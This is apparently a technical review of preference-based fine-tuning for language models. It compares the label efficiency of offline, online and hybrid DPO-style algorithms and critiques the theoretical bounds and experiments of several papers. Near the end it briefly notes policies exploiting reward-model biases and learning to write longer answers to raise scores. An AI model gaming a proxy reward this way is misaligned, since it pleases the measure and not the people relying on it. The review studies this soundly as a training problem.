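The base model supplies readable answers to compare, and it also limits which responses an algorithm can realistically learn to give. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this limit. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the optimal policy can make a response at most e^(1/η) times as likely as it was under the base model. With η = 0.1, that is 22,026 times. A response that the base model gives once in 20,000 samples can therefore become common, but one that it gives once in 10 billion will still appear less than once in 450,000.

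XPO has a similar limit, because its theory assumes that no policy's probabilities differ from the base model's by more than a factor of e^(V/η). It can find responses that the base model gives very rarely, but not ones that it never gives. Xie and colleagues write that XPO can explore outside the support of the initial model, meaning the set of responses to which that model gives nonzero probability. Read literally, this is too strong, since they also define the DPO loss as infinite for a policy that does so.

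Responses that the base model rarely gives are hard to find without exploration. If a response has a base-model probability of 1 in 20,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in any of the first 10,000 labeled pairs sampled from the base model. Until it appears in a labeled pair, the policy becomes more likely to give it only if it resembles other responses that have won their comparisons.

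Xie and colleagues prove that this can stop online DPO from working. Their example has one prompt and two responses, and the base model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO samples both responses from its current policy and has no extra term for exploration. For any η below about 0.087, they show that there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy falls short of the best by at least 1/8 throughout the first

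½ × e^(1/(8η))

rounds, with one label per round. This is only 6 rounds for η = 0.05, but it is about 134,000 for η = 0.01 and 36 billion for η = 0.005. New labels and on-policy responses don't help here, because the oracle keeps comparing the same poor response with itself.

Xie and colleagues use "hybrid" for online algorithms whose guarantees require a base model with good coverage. This is yet another meaning of the word, but it highlights that good coverage in the base model can partly replace a starting dataset.

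### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

Wu and colleagues argue that an algorithm can learn without a bonus for uncertainty, even when it starts with no dataset. They analyse greedy sampling, which pairs a response from the current best policy with one from the base model. GSHF pairs responses the same way when it has a good starting dataset.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy algorithm can fail because it settles on one action and never tries the others. The KL penalty prevents this. The optimal policy for any reward estimate remains random and stays within a factor of e^(1/η) of the base model, so every response that could matter keeps some chance of appearing. Wu and colleagues prove that the regret grows in proportion to

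e^(1/η) × log T,

multiplied by a measure of how complicated the possible preferences are. Their proof doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, and they obtain the same logarithmic growth with it. Earlier work on preferences without underlying rewards had only shown growth of √T and had relied on optimism. In simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as more elaborate methods.

The logarithm is a large improvement for long runs, but the factor in front of it can cancel the benefit. If all other constants are 1, e^(1/η) × log T falls below √T after about 210 labels when η = 1, but only after about 340 billion when η = 0.1.

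So the two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues show that sampling without exploration can need a number of labels exponential in 1/η, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee contains the same kind of exponential. Kim and colleagues' bound for on-policy DPO also gets worse when the base model has poor coverage. With a strong KL penalty, the best policy stays close to the base model, so ordinary sampling produces nearly all the responses needed to learn it, but with a weak penalty, the best policy may depend on responses that ordinary sampling almost never produces. The dispute is about which case describes language models.

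The size of η alone cannot settle this, because both results concern worst cases. An extremely rare answer can still be easy to learn if its good qualities also appear separately. Suppose an ideal explanation has three independent qualities, each present in 1% of the base model's answers. All three occur together once in a million answers, but about 2% of pairs differ in any given quality, so the algorithm can learn each one separately from the oracle's labels. If training multiplies the odds of each quality by 36, all three appear together in about one answer in 50. With on-policy sampling, steps like these can move a policy far from its initial model. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that PPO can produce a policy with a KL divergence of more than 25 from its initial model, which means that its responses are typically billions of times as likely as they were at the start.

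Now suppose the three virtues are the three steps of a proof, and a proof with any step missing is worthless. Comparisons between incomplete proofs provide no useful signal, so the algorithm can find the first complete one only by chance. For cases like this, Xie and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to produce novel and correct proofs without deliberate exploration.

Exploration doesn't guarantee success in this case either. XPO makes untried responses more likely, but most of them are also wrong. It can find the proof efficiently only if the policies it considers are related closely enough that a label on one attempt rules out many others. If the correct proof has nothing in common with any other response, the algorithm has to try the possibilities one by one.

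## Does a starting dataset reduce the number of new labels needed?

A fully online algorithm uses many of its labels to find out which responses are good. Old preference pairs could provide some of this information in advance. Bose and colleagues make the strongest case that they do. Their algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HPO), adds old pairs to XPO, and they claim it needs fewer labels than any possible purely offline or fully online algorithm.

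A starting dataset can reduce the number of new labels needed while increasing the total number used. Suppose a developer would need 10,000 labels from scratch, but only 6,000 new ones on top of a starting dataset of 10,000. That saves 4,000 new labels, but the run uses 16,000 in total instead of 10,000. This is worthwhile if the old labels were free, but not if the developer had to collect them first.

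### How HPO uses the old pairs

HPO follows XPO's procedure for T rounds, except that before each update it draws γ pairs from the starting dataset and combines them with all the new pairs so far. The DPO loss then covers both.

With γ = 0, the algorithm is identical to the one Xie and colleagues proposed. With γ = 500, old pairs make up 98% of the data after ten new labels and a third after 1,000. Bose and colleagues warn that a very large γ may hinder exploration and a very small one wastes the old data, so they tie γ to the number of rounds.

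Their Theorem 1 bounds the shortfall of the trained policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms in T, it says

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (V + R) × e^(2R) × √((1 + γ/T) × SEC × log|Π| / T),

where V, R and |Π| mean the same as in XPO's bound. SEC is the sequential exploration coefficient, which measures how often a policy that fits the earlier pairs can still be wrong about the next one. Let g be the error in the reward difference that DPO's formula implies for a pair. Each round adds

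(average g on the new pair)² / (sum of g² over earlier new pairs + γ × average g² over old pairs),

with the denominator never smaller than V². (The formal definition of SEC also multiplies the old pairs' term by t − 1 in round t, but the proofs need the version given here.)

Suppose V = 1 and a policy's estimate of an analogy's value in an explanation is off by 1. If all earlier pairs tested only whether the explanation mentions scattering, they don't reveal the error, and the round adds 1 to SEC. If 100 earlier pairs tested analogies, the round adds only 0.01. A starting dataset can therefore lower SEC if its pairs test such features before the run begins. It also raises the factor 1 + γ/T, so the bound improves only if SEC falls by more than that factor rises.

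### The claim to beat both lower bounds

To compare HPO with other algorithms, Bose and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Then log|Π| is about d, and without old data SEC is also about d, so the squared shortfall is on the order of d²/T. They prove that no fully online algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The corresponding limit for an offline algorithm with n pairs is d²/n.

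Both proofs start from known limits on how few noisy numerical scores an algorithm can learn from. If Gumbel noise, which follows a lopsided bell curve, is added to the rewards of two responses, the response with the higher total wins with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so two noisy scores are enough to simulate one comparison. An algorithm that could learn from very few comparisons could therefore also learn from very few scores, which the known limits rule out.

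HPO's bound on the squared shortfall replaces one factor of d with a smaller number:

d × d_hyb / T.

Here d_hyb is the number of directions in feature space that the old pairs leave unexplored. For each direction, let λ be the average squared difference between the two responses of an old pair along that direction. A direction counts as unexplored if λ is no larger than about 1/T. The next table shows what this would mean for d = 100 and a shortfall of 0.1, with all constants set to 1:

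| Algorithm | Bound on squared shortfall | Labels for a shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | At least d²/n in the worst case | 1,000,000 old |
| Fully online | At least d²/T in the worst case | 1,000,000 new |
| HPO with d_hyb = 25 | At most d × d_hyb/T | 250,000 new |

The old data don't have to include responses similar to the best policy's. In a linear reward model, comparisons between poor answers that differ in whether they use an analogy still show how much an analogy affects the reward. Requiring such differences is weaker than the coverage condition in GSHF's Theorem 2, which concerns the direction from the base model to the best policy.

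However, the comparison in the table is uneven. A worst-case lower bound means that every algorithm needs at least that many labels on some problem, while HPO's bound improves only for problems that come with a good starting dataset. An offline algorithm given the same dataset might also need far fewer labels than its worst case. A fully online algorithm doesn't get the dataset, so HPO may need fewer new labels only because it starts with labels that the online algorithm doesn't have.

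HPO's bound on the squared shortfall also contains a constant factor of e^(4R), about 55 for R = 1, which the lower bounds lack. Assuming the remaining constants are equal, HPO's bound would fall below d²/T only if the old data left at most one direction in 100 unexplored.

The lower bounds also don't account for the KL penalty, since the proof treats the objective as plain reward. With a fixed penalty, learning can be faster. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites an online algorithm for bandits with a KL penalty that needs on the order of 1/ε samples for a shortfall of ε, instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The same analysis shows that an offline algorithm can also achieve the 1/ε rate if its data cover every policy well. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic regret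 for greedy sampling also suggests that the penalty allows faster learning. So an algorithm may be able to beat d²/T in the setting HPO was designed for, and doing so would not show that old data are necessary.

### A hundred labels that count as full coverage

The more serious problem is that the hybrid bound does not include the number of old labels. The December 2024 text measures coverage by λ, an average over old pairs, which is the same for 100 pairs as for 100 million in the same proportions.

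Suppose d = 100, T = 10,000, and the starting dataset has 100 pairs, one for each feature, whose responses differ only in that feature, by 1. Every direction then has λ = 0.01, far above the threshold of 1/T = 0.0001. All 100 directions count as explored, so d_hyb is zero and the formula d × d_hyb/T gives a shortfall of zero.

A hundred labels cannot support that. If each feature changes the reward by 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time, so about 45 of the 100 verdicts will be wrong. With γ = 10,000, HPO draws each old label about 100 times per round, so one wrong verdict is counted as about 100 wins for the worse response and no losses. In the proof, each draw counts as independent evidence, even though the oracle judged the pair only once.

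There is a second gap in the proof, where it drops the explored directions. In the linear case, the bound on SEC is twice the sum, over all directions, of

ln(1 + 4T / (γλ)),

where λ now includes a small extra amount, V²/γ. The proof sets γ to about T and keeps only the directions where λ is at most about 1/T. But the other terms don't vanish. With T = 10,000 and V = 1, each direction contributes as follows:

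| Case | λ | ln(1 + 4T/(γλ)) | After multiplying by 1 + γ/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the old data (γ = 0) | n/a | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| γ = 10,000, unexplored direction | 0.0001 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| γ = 10,000, explored direction | 0.01 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

An explored direction still contributes more than half as much to the total as an unexplored one, and the factor 1 + γ/T doubles that total. Even with all 100 directions explored in the old data, the bound on the squared shortfall is 13% higher than if the algorithm had discarded the dataset.

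Better data would make little difference. The linear model limits each response's feature vector to a length of 1, so the vectors for two responses can differ by at most 2, and the 100 values of λ can add up to at most about 4. If every direction had λ = 0.04, the value in the last column would be 9.2. Lowering γ to about a fifth of T would reduce it to 7.4, which is 30% less than with no old data. This saving is the size of a logarithmic factor, which the theorem leaves out.

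### What survives of HPO's guarantee

Some of these problems look fixable. If the algorithm uses each old pair at most once per round, γ cannot exceed the number of old labels, so 100 old labels can no longer be counted as 10,000. The proof also loosens the bound by replacing the sum of 1/(γ + t − 1) over the rounds t with log T. When γ and T are both 10,000, the sum is about 0.7 and log T is 9.2. Keeping the sum would make the bound much tighter, provided that the old labels are independent and the other steps hold, but the bound would then depend on the number of old labels and lose the simple form d × d_hyb/T.

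The idea behind d_hyb, that new labels should go where the old ones have not been, doesn't need the theorem. Suppose that 100 comparisons per direction are enough for a good policy, so a run from scratch needs 10,000 labels for 100 directions, if it spreads them perfectly. Different starting datasets would then save different amounts:

| Starting dataset | New labels needed | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
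| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 labels, one per direction | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 7,500 labels, 100 in each of 75 directions | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 labels, spread over the same 75 directions | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 10,000 labels, all in one direction | 9,900 | 19,900 |

In this simple model, an old label replaces one new label only if it is in a useful place, rather than one that already has many labels. A starting dataset can therefore reduce the number of new labels needed by at most its own size, and it never lowers the total number of old and new labels needed.

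Bose and colleagues presented HPO again at an ICLR workshop in 2025. In the abstract, they still claim better sample efficiency than both purely offline and purely online learning, with matching lower bounds. The upper bound, as stated in 2024, does not establish this improvement.

### The simulation

Bose and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the proof. It used a linear bandit and no language model. Each prompt was a pair of random numbers, and there were 500 possible responses. A fixed neural network turned each prompt and response into 100 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The starting dataset had 500 pairs of responses from the base model.

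The paper compared HPO, with γ = 500, against online DPO and an online version of VPO, which it treats as equivalent to XPO. At each point on the horizontal axis, all algorithms had seen the same number of labels. At 750, for example, HPO had used 500 old labels and 250 new ones, while the online algorithms had used 750 new ones. Regret was counted only after the first 500 labels, so the online algorithms' earlier mistakes were excluded.

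HPO's regret grew much more slowly than that of the online algorithms, and its policies had the smallest shortfall. Algorithms that trained only on the 500 old pairs did worse than the online ones. The old labels therefore helped when HPO could add new ones, but they were not enough by themselves.

HPO came out ahead with the same total number of labels, which is a stronger result than the simple model above would predict. The reason is unclear. The online algorithms could choose their first 500 comparisons, so those labels should have been worth at least as much as 500 pairs from the base model. Part of the gap may come from the optimisation. The experimenters approximated each update with 20 gradient steps and tried only two exploration strengths, 1 and 10. An algorithm that starts with 500 pairs to fit may be less sensitive to both choices than one that starts with none.

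The setting also favoured old data. The same simulated oracle labelled the old and new pairs, the true reward was linear in the features, and there were five old pairs for every unknown weight. None of these conditions holds for a language model trained on a public dataset.

### When old data help with ordinary rewards

Researchers studied the same question earlier for reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, and one of their best-known results is negative. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang et al., 2021) considers a learner that can explore freely and can also sample from a reference policy that somewhat resembles the best policy. There are S situations, A possible actions in each, and H steps in an episode. The best policy takes any given action in any given situation at most C* times as often as the reference policy does, so a smaller C* means a better reference policy.

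One option is to collect data only from the reference policy and then train offline. This takes on the order of

H³ × S × C* / ε²

episodes to get within ε of the best policy. Exploring from scratch takes H³ × S × A / ε². Xie, Jiang and colleagues prove that every algorithm, however it mixes the two, needs at least

H³ × S × min(C*, A) / ε²

in the worst case. So the learner should use whichever source is better, and a mixture can save little more than constants and logarithms.

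Suppose a task has one step with 500 possible actions. If the reference policy takes the best action 5% of the time, C* is 20, and sampling from the policy needs 1/25 as many episodes as exploring from scratch. If it takes the best action once in 10,000 episodes, C* is 10,000, and exploring from scratch needs 1/20 as many episodes as sampling from the policy. Doing both doesn't help in either case.

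The result concerns the total number of episodes, including those collected with the reference policy. Tan, Fan and Wei (2024) point out in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* that the limit applies when the learner can choose the ratio of offline to online samples. A developer who already has a fixed dataset can't choose that ratio, so what matters is how much the new samples can add.

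The limit also holds only if the reference policy covers everything the best policy does. If the reference policy covers only the early steps of an episode, a mixture can beat both pure strategies, and Xie, Jiang and colleagues give an algorithm that does so in certain cases. For example, a support chatbot with plenty of data on how to open a conversation but none on how to resolve a complaint can sensibly learn the opening from the old data and explore only the rest.

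Tan and colleagues generalise this. They divide the possible situations and actions into a part that the old data cover well and a part that needs exploration, and bound the error in each separately. The error in the covered part shrinks as the number of old samples grows, while the error in the other part shrinks as new samples are added. The second error also depends on the number of dimensions of the part that needs exploration, which plays the same role as d_hyb. Unlike HPO's bound, theirs includes both sample sizes, so 100 old samples cannot count as full coverage.

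RAPPEL is designed to learn a good final policy. It first explores what the old data don't cover, without using the reward, and then trains pessimistically on the combined data. Its error bound is never worse than the best possible bound for offline learning. HYRULE is designed to perform well during training. It starts an online algorithm with estimates from the old data, and its regret bound is never worse than the best possible bound for online learning. Both algorithms' bounds can be better than these limits, and neither algorithm requires the old data to cover the best policy.

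Tan and colleagues note that when old data are cheap and plentiful, most of the error comes from the term for the new samples. A developer who has a million old pairs and gets another million of the same kind should therefore expect to need almost as many new labels as before, because these pairs don't cover what remains to be learned.

Old data can also save computing time. *Hybrid RL* (2022) introduced Hy-Q, an algorithm that combines old and new data to avoid computational problems faced by purely offline and purely online methods. According to *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025), Hy-Q can avoid deliberate exploration, which is intractable in general, if the old data are good. But Hy-Q's guarantee can become arbitrarily bad as the old data get worse. The 2025 paper's own guarantee reverts to that of online learning when the old data are poor, which limits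 the harm a bad dataset can do.

*Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) tests the effect of dataset size in simulations with numerical rewards, where the learner picks a set of actions at once and starts with 10, 50 or 200 old samples. The hybrid algorithm beat a purely online one at each size, and its lead grew with the dataset. With 200 old samples, its regret stopped growing, which means the old data had removed the need for further exploration. The hybrid algorithm's lead over a purely offline one was largest when old data were scarce. With biased old data, it matched or beat the other algorithms.

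In June 2026, Chandak and colleagues described the trade-off between offline and online learning as still poorly understood in structured settings, by which they mean problems where one action gives information about others. Language models are an extreme case of such settings.

### Newer bounds for preferences

Results on numerical rewards don't automatically apply to preference learning, because preference labels depend only on differences in reward and provide little information about large differences. One could fit a reward model to the old preferences and use its scores in a hybrid algorithm designed for numerical rewards, but Agnihotri argues that converting one kind of feedback into the other undermines a fair comparison.

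A few results since HPO address preferences directly. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines existing expert demonstrations with new preference labels and proves that the demonstrations improve the regret bound. It contrasts this with earlier theory for numerical rewards, in which pre-training on non-expert data brought no statistical improvement. Demonstrations are not preference pairs, though, and the closest equivalent for a language model is the usual fine-tuning on good answers. The result is a reason to expect that fine-tuning to reduce the number of new labels needed, but it doesn't show how much old comparisons would add.

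PSPL, from *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, uses old comparisons to form its initial beliefs about the reward, without assuming anything about the policy that produced the responses. It can explore freely in the online phase because only the final policy counts. Its method, top-two posterior sampling, draws two guesses from the current beliefs and has the rater compare the behaviour that each recommends. The guesses differ where the old data are uninformative, so new labels go mainly to what those data leave uncertain. The paper treats online learning as essential here, since the old data may be biased, come from the wrong distribution, or reflect a rater who judges poorly.

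The savings in new labels and in total labels can differ greatly. In the earlier example with ten features, the two-round design by Kim and colleagues could use 150,000 old labels and 50,000 new ones, ignoring constant factors. A developer who already owned exactly the right 150,000 labels would need to buy only the 50,000 new ones, while a developer who owned none would have to buy all 200,000.

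### When old labels can lower the total

In the simple model with 100 directions, old labels only replaced new ones, because the algorithm could make any comparison. With a real policy, it can compare only responses that the policy produces. Online DPO can stall when the base model almost never produces the better of two responses. Kim and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Foster and colleagues in which every algorithm that starts from such a model, offline or online, needs exponentially many samples.

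This result does not apply to a starting dataset whose responses come from another source. In the earlier example, the base model gives an excellent explanation once in 20,000 samples, so a run that samples from the base model needs 10,000 labels on average before the explanation first appears in a labeled pair. Twenty old pairs that compare a stronger model's version of the explanation with ordinary answers would be far more informative than those 10,000 labels. The optimal policy here gives the explanation about half the time, so a policy that learned this from the old pairs could produce it regularly from the first round.

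Twenty old labels would then save thousands of new ones, and the total number of labels would also fall by thousands. A dataset of the base model's own responses, however large, can save new labels only if the developer does the same search in advance, which does not reduce the total. The saving also requires the policy to give the old response a high probability, or to generalise from it to similar responses of its own. If training only raises the score of a text that the policy still almost never writes, the developer has to search for a good explanation again, starting from the policy's own samples.

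## What have experiments with language models found?

Most experiments on language models compare offline learning with either hybrid or fully online learning. Training on labels for responses from an improving policy usually gives better results, but the reason is harder to identify because many studies change the number of labels, the age of the responses and the training method at the same time. The labels usually come from a reward model or another language model, not a person.

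### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, ranging from creative writing to coding and science. Their oracle was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human judgements. It converted its scores into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and sampled each label from those probabilities, so the labels were noisy, as people's are.

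For each prompt, their offline algorithm collected one label comparing two responses from the base model. It then fitted a reward model to the labels and trained the policy against that reward model. Their fully online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline one's performance with 200,000. They measured performance by how often the oracle preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's on 1,000 new prompts.

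The online algorithm works in very small rounds:

1. Take 64 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Pick two of the 16 responses to each prompt and ask the oracle which is better.
3. Update the reward model on these 64 labels.
4. For each prompt, update the policy on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
5. Sample 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and, without asking the oracle, update the policy on two pairs per prompt that the reward model ranks.

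A simple version picks the two responses in step 2 at random. The full version chooses them based on the reward model's uncertainty, which it estimates with an ensemble of output layers. This is deliberate exploration, unlike ordinary online sampling, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes as passive.

Each round uses 64 oracle labels but trains the policy on 256 pairs. Even for the labelled pairs, the policy learns from the reward model's estimate, not the oracle's label. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which did somewhat better than offline learning but was not competitive with their main algorithm.

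The researchers also had to fix an instability in earlier online algorithms, which improved for a while and then collapsed. In the basic update, the training signal for a response is its estimated probability of winning minus one half, so a response with a 73% chance of winning gets +0.23 and its rival gets −0.23. The fix adds a small positive constant to both signals. A constant of 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.28 and −0.18. A plausible explanation for the collapse is that the original update pushes losing responses down as hard as it pushes winning ones up, and some of the lost probability goes to text that nobody has judged, as can happen with DPO.

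Small rounds are practical here because the algorithm keeps updating the same two models. The usual alternative is to go back to the base model after each large round of labels and retrain on all the data collected so far. Asghari and colleagues also included this method, with 25,600 labels per round. Eight rounds provide 3,200 batches of new data, but the reward model trains on 14,400 batches in total because each round repeats all the earlier ones. With rounds a tenth as long, the total for the same amount of new data would be about 130,000.

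The tenfold saving is for the full algorithm, so it combines the effects of on-policy responses, frequent updates, the added constant and exploration. For exploration alone, Asghari and colleagues say earlier studies found savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. They took care with the offline baseline, tuning it as well and keeping its best checkpoint. But the same simulated oracle supplied the labels and judged the results, and the paper deliberately leaves out some details needed to reproduce them.

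They also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used. Ratios like this grow quickly when extra labels bring little improvement. If offline learning gained only 2 points of win rate for every tenfold increase in labels, an algorithm that was 2 points better would count as ten times as efficient, and one that was 6 points better would count as 1,000 times as efficient.

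### On-policy training over several rounds

Kim and colleagues tested whether on-policy DPO keeps improving from round to round, as their theory predicts. In their first experiment, they trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries. The on-policy version trained on newly generated and labelled pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy version made five passes over the pairs from round one.

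On-policy DPO did much better than off-policy DPO in both reward and win rate, averaged over five runs. Off-policy DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. The design largely follows the 2024 experiment by Guo and colleagues that introduced DPO with online AI feedback, and Kim and colleagues say their result confirms it with publicly available models. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* had also already reported an advantage for online methods in 2024.

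Their second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model called ArmoRM as the oracle. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Sets of labels used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 1 | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round one | 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round two | 2 | 43.2% |
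| On-policy DPO, round three | 3 | 45.4% |

On-policy DPO finished 4 points ahead, but it had received three sets of labels by then. It was behind after one round, which suggests that additional passes over the same labels helped. The experiment has no version that collects new labels on new base-model responses in each round, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from more labels and how much from comparing better responses. Kim and colleagues' theory predicts that the source of the responses matters a great deal, but this experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of more labels.

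The advantage was also smaller on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the two versions usually scored within a point of each other. Off-policy DPO scored higher on ARC, a set of science questions (65.6% against 64.5%), and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%).

On-policy responses do not guarantee steady progress either. Kim and colleagues also ran REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward-model scores and penalises distance from the previous round's policy rather than from the base model. Its win rate rose from 40.8% to 43.8% over three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

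The theory gives a reason to expect such a decline. If every round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/η), k rounds multiply the base model's by exp(kr/η), which is the same as dividing η by k. In the first sky example, an η of 1 gives the good answer a probability of 48%, but four such rounds would raise it to 95%. The penalty therefore weakens even though its setting stays the same. Kim and colleagues modified REBEL to subtract part of the reward that earlier rounds had already built into the policy. This version was still improving in round five, when it reached 44.1%. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, though, so a drop of less than a point is weak evidence by itself.

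### How often do the responses need refreshing?

An algorithm that samples from its latest policy has to pause training while that policy generates text. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that the samples come from the latest policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with DPO and varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the copy that generates responses. With s = 1 the responses are always on-policy, and with s = ∞ they all come from the initial model.

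The experiments used two kinds of task. The general instruction task used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the model on the best and the worst. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The experiments also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

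The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a version of GPT-4 as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, s = ∞ | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | not listed | not listed |
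| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not listed | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58–59% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58–59% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved scores on both Math500 and AlpacaEval about half as much as the versions that refreshed their responses. How often those versions refreshed them made little difference. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online training performs about as well as fully online training and lets the system generate many responses in parallel.

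Arena-Hard is a partial exception. Refreshing at every step scored 50.4 there, and refreshing every five steps did nearly as well, but refreshing every ten steps scored only 43.0. So the delay may matter for some tasks or some judges.

This result is compatible with the view of Asghari and colleagues that periodic retraining improves as its rounds get shorter, if the benefit of shorter rounds levels off once they are short enough. Their periodic version collected 400 batches before each update of the policy that generates responses, while the longest finite delay in the table is 100 steps.

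The experiment is also more informative about computing than about people's time. The instruction task ran for 1,500 steps, so even s = 10 means 150 rounds of new responses. A reward model can easily label each round, but a project that collects human labels once a week would take almost three years.

### A comparison with equal numbers of labels

The main experiment by Xiong and colleagues is smaller and older, but it gives the offline and hybrid algorithms the same budget of 77,000 labels. For the hybrid algorithm, these were 25,000 old labels and 52,000 new ones over three rounds. The model was OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, the prompts came from Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness conversations, and the oracle was UltraRM-13B. All the preference algorithms used η = 0.1.

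In the table, the gold reward is the oracle's average score for each policy's answers to test prompts. The next column is the same measure on prompts from UltraFeedback, which none of the policies had trained on. GPT-4 also compared each policy with offline DPO on 100 prompts, with ties counting as half a win:

| Algorithm | Gold reward | Gold reward, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 score against DPO | Average response length |
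|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53% | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 56.5% | 240 |
| Hybrid GSHF | 2.67 | 2.46 | 64.5% | 263 |

The hybrid algorithm beat offline DPO by 0.52, although Xiong and colleagues used the oracle to choose DPO's best checkpoint, which helped DPO. The hybrid policy also improved from one round to the next at any given distance from the base model, so its gains did not come only from moving further away.

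Multi-step RSO, however, beat offline DPO by 0.44 with pseudo-labels and no new oracle labels. That is about 85% of the hybrid algorithm's gain of 0.52, so better use of the old labels can achieve most of the hybrid's lead over plain DPO. HyPO's gains over DPO, which came from unlabelled responses, also support this.

The 85% figure depends on the measure. The share is 93% on the UltraFeedback prompts but 45% by GPT-4's verdicts. The 45% is very uncertain because GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4's verdicts on the UltraFeedback prompts can't be used to resolve this, because the paper reports them inconsistently. One table gives the hybrid algorithm a score of 59%, while the counts in another work out to 52%.

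Response length also complicates the comparison, because reward models often favour longer answers. The hybrid policy's average length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Multi-step RSO's answers were about as long as DPO's, so length cannot explain its gain. The hybrid's answers were 10% longer than multi-step RSO's, which could account for some of the remaining difference of 0.08 in reward. That difference is small, since under the Bradley-Terry model a response with a reward 0.08 higher is preferred 52% of the time. Length was clearly not the only factor, because ordinary RSO gave the longest answers and scored well below the hybrid.

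New labels are still useful. The hybrid algorithm ran DPO directly on its labels and had no separate reward model to produce pseudo-labels, so it lacked one of RSO's advantages. Asghari and colleagues developed an algorithm that collects new labels and also uses the resulting reward model to rank many more pairs, which may be partly why it needs so few labels.

In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues ran their from-scratch algorithm on Zephyr, a stronger model with 7 billion parameters. The policy passed the offline DPO baseline in the second round, and after three rounds it had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its unadjusted win rate was 30.5%, so the policy had again learned to write longer answers. A later version reached a length-adjusted 34.8%, but it had a stronger reward model and better prompts. These results can't show whether a starting dataset helps,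 because the hybrid run used the 3-billion-parameter model and the from-scratch run used the larger one.

### Experiments in which offline training held its own

Offline DPO did better than online DPO in one 2026 test, the opposite of the usual result. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) studied preference learning in several European languages, with labels from Skywork, a reward model trained only on English preferences. The test compared the two methods on EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, using seven Danish benchmarks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score and was less stable.

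Their explanation is that an external reward model has biases, and a policy that keeps optimising against it learns to exploit them. In offline training, the reward model labels the pairs only once, so the policy cannot adapt to its errors. This over-optimisation could well happen here, but Lanchantin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also used external reward models and found that online training did better, so using an external reward model does not by itself explain the result.

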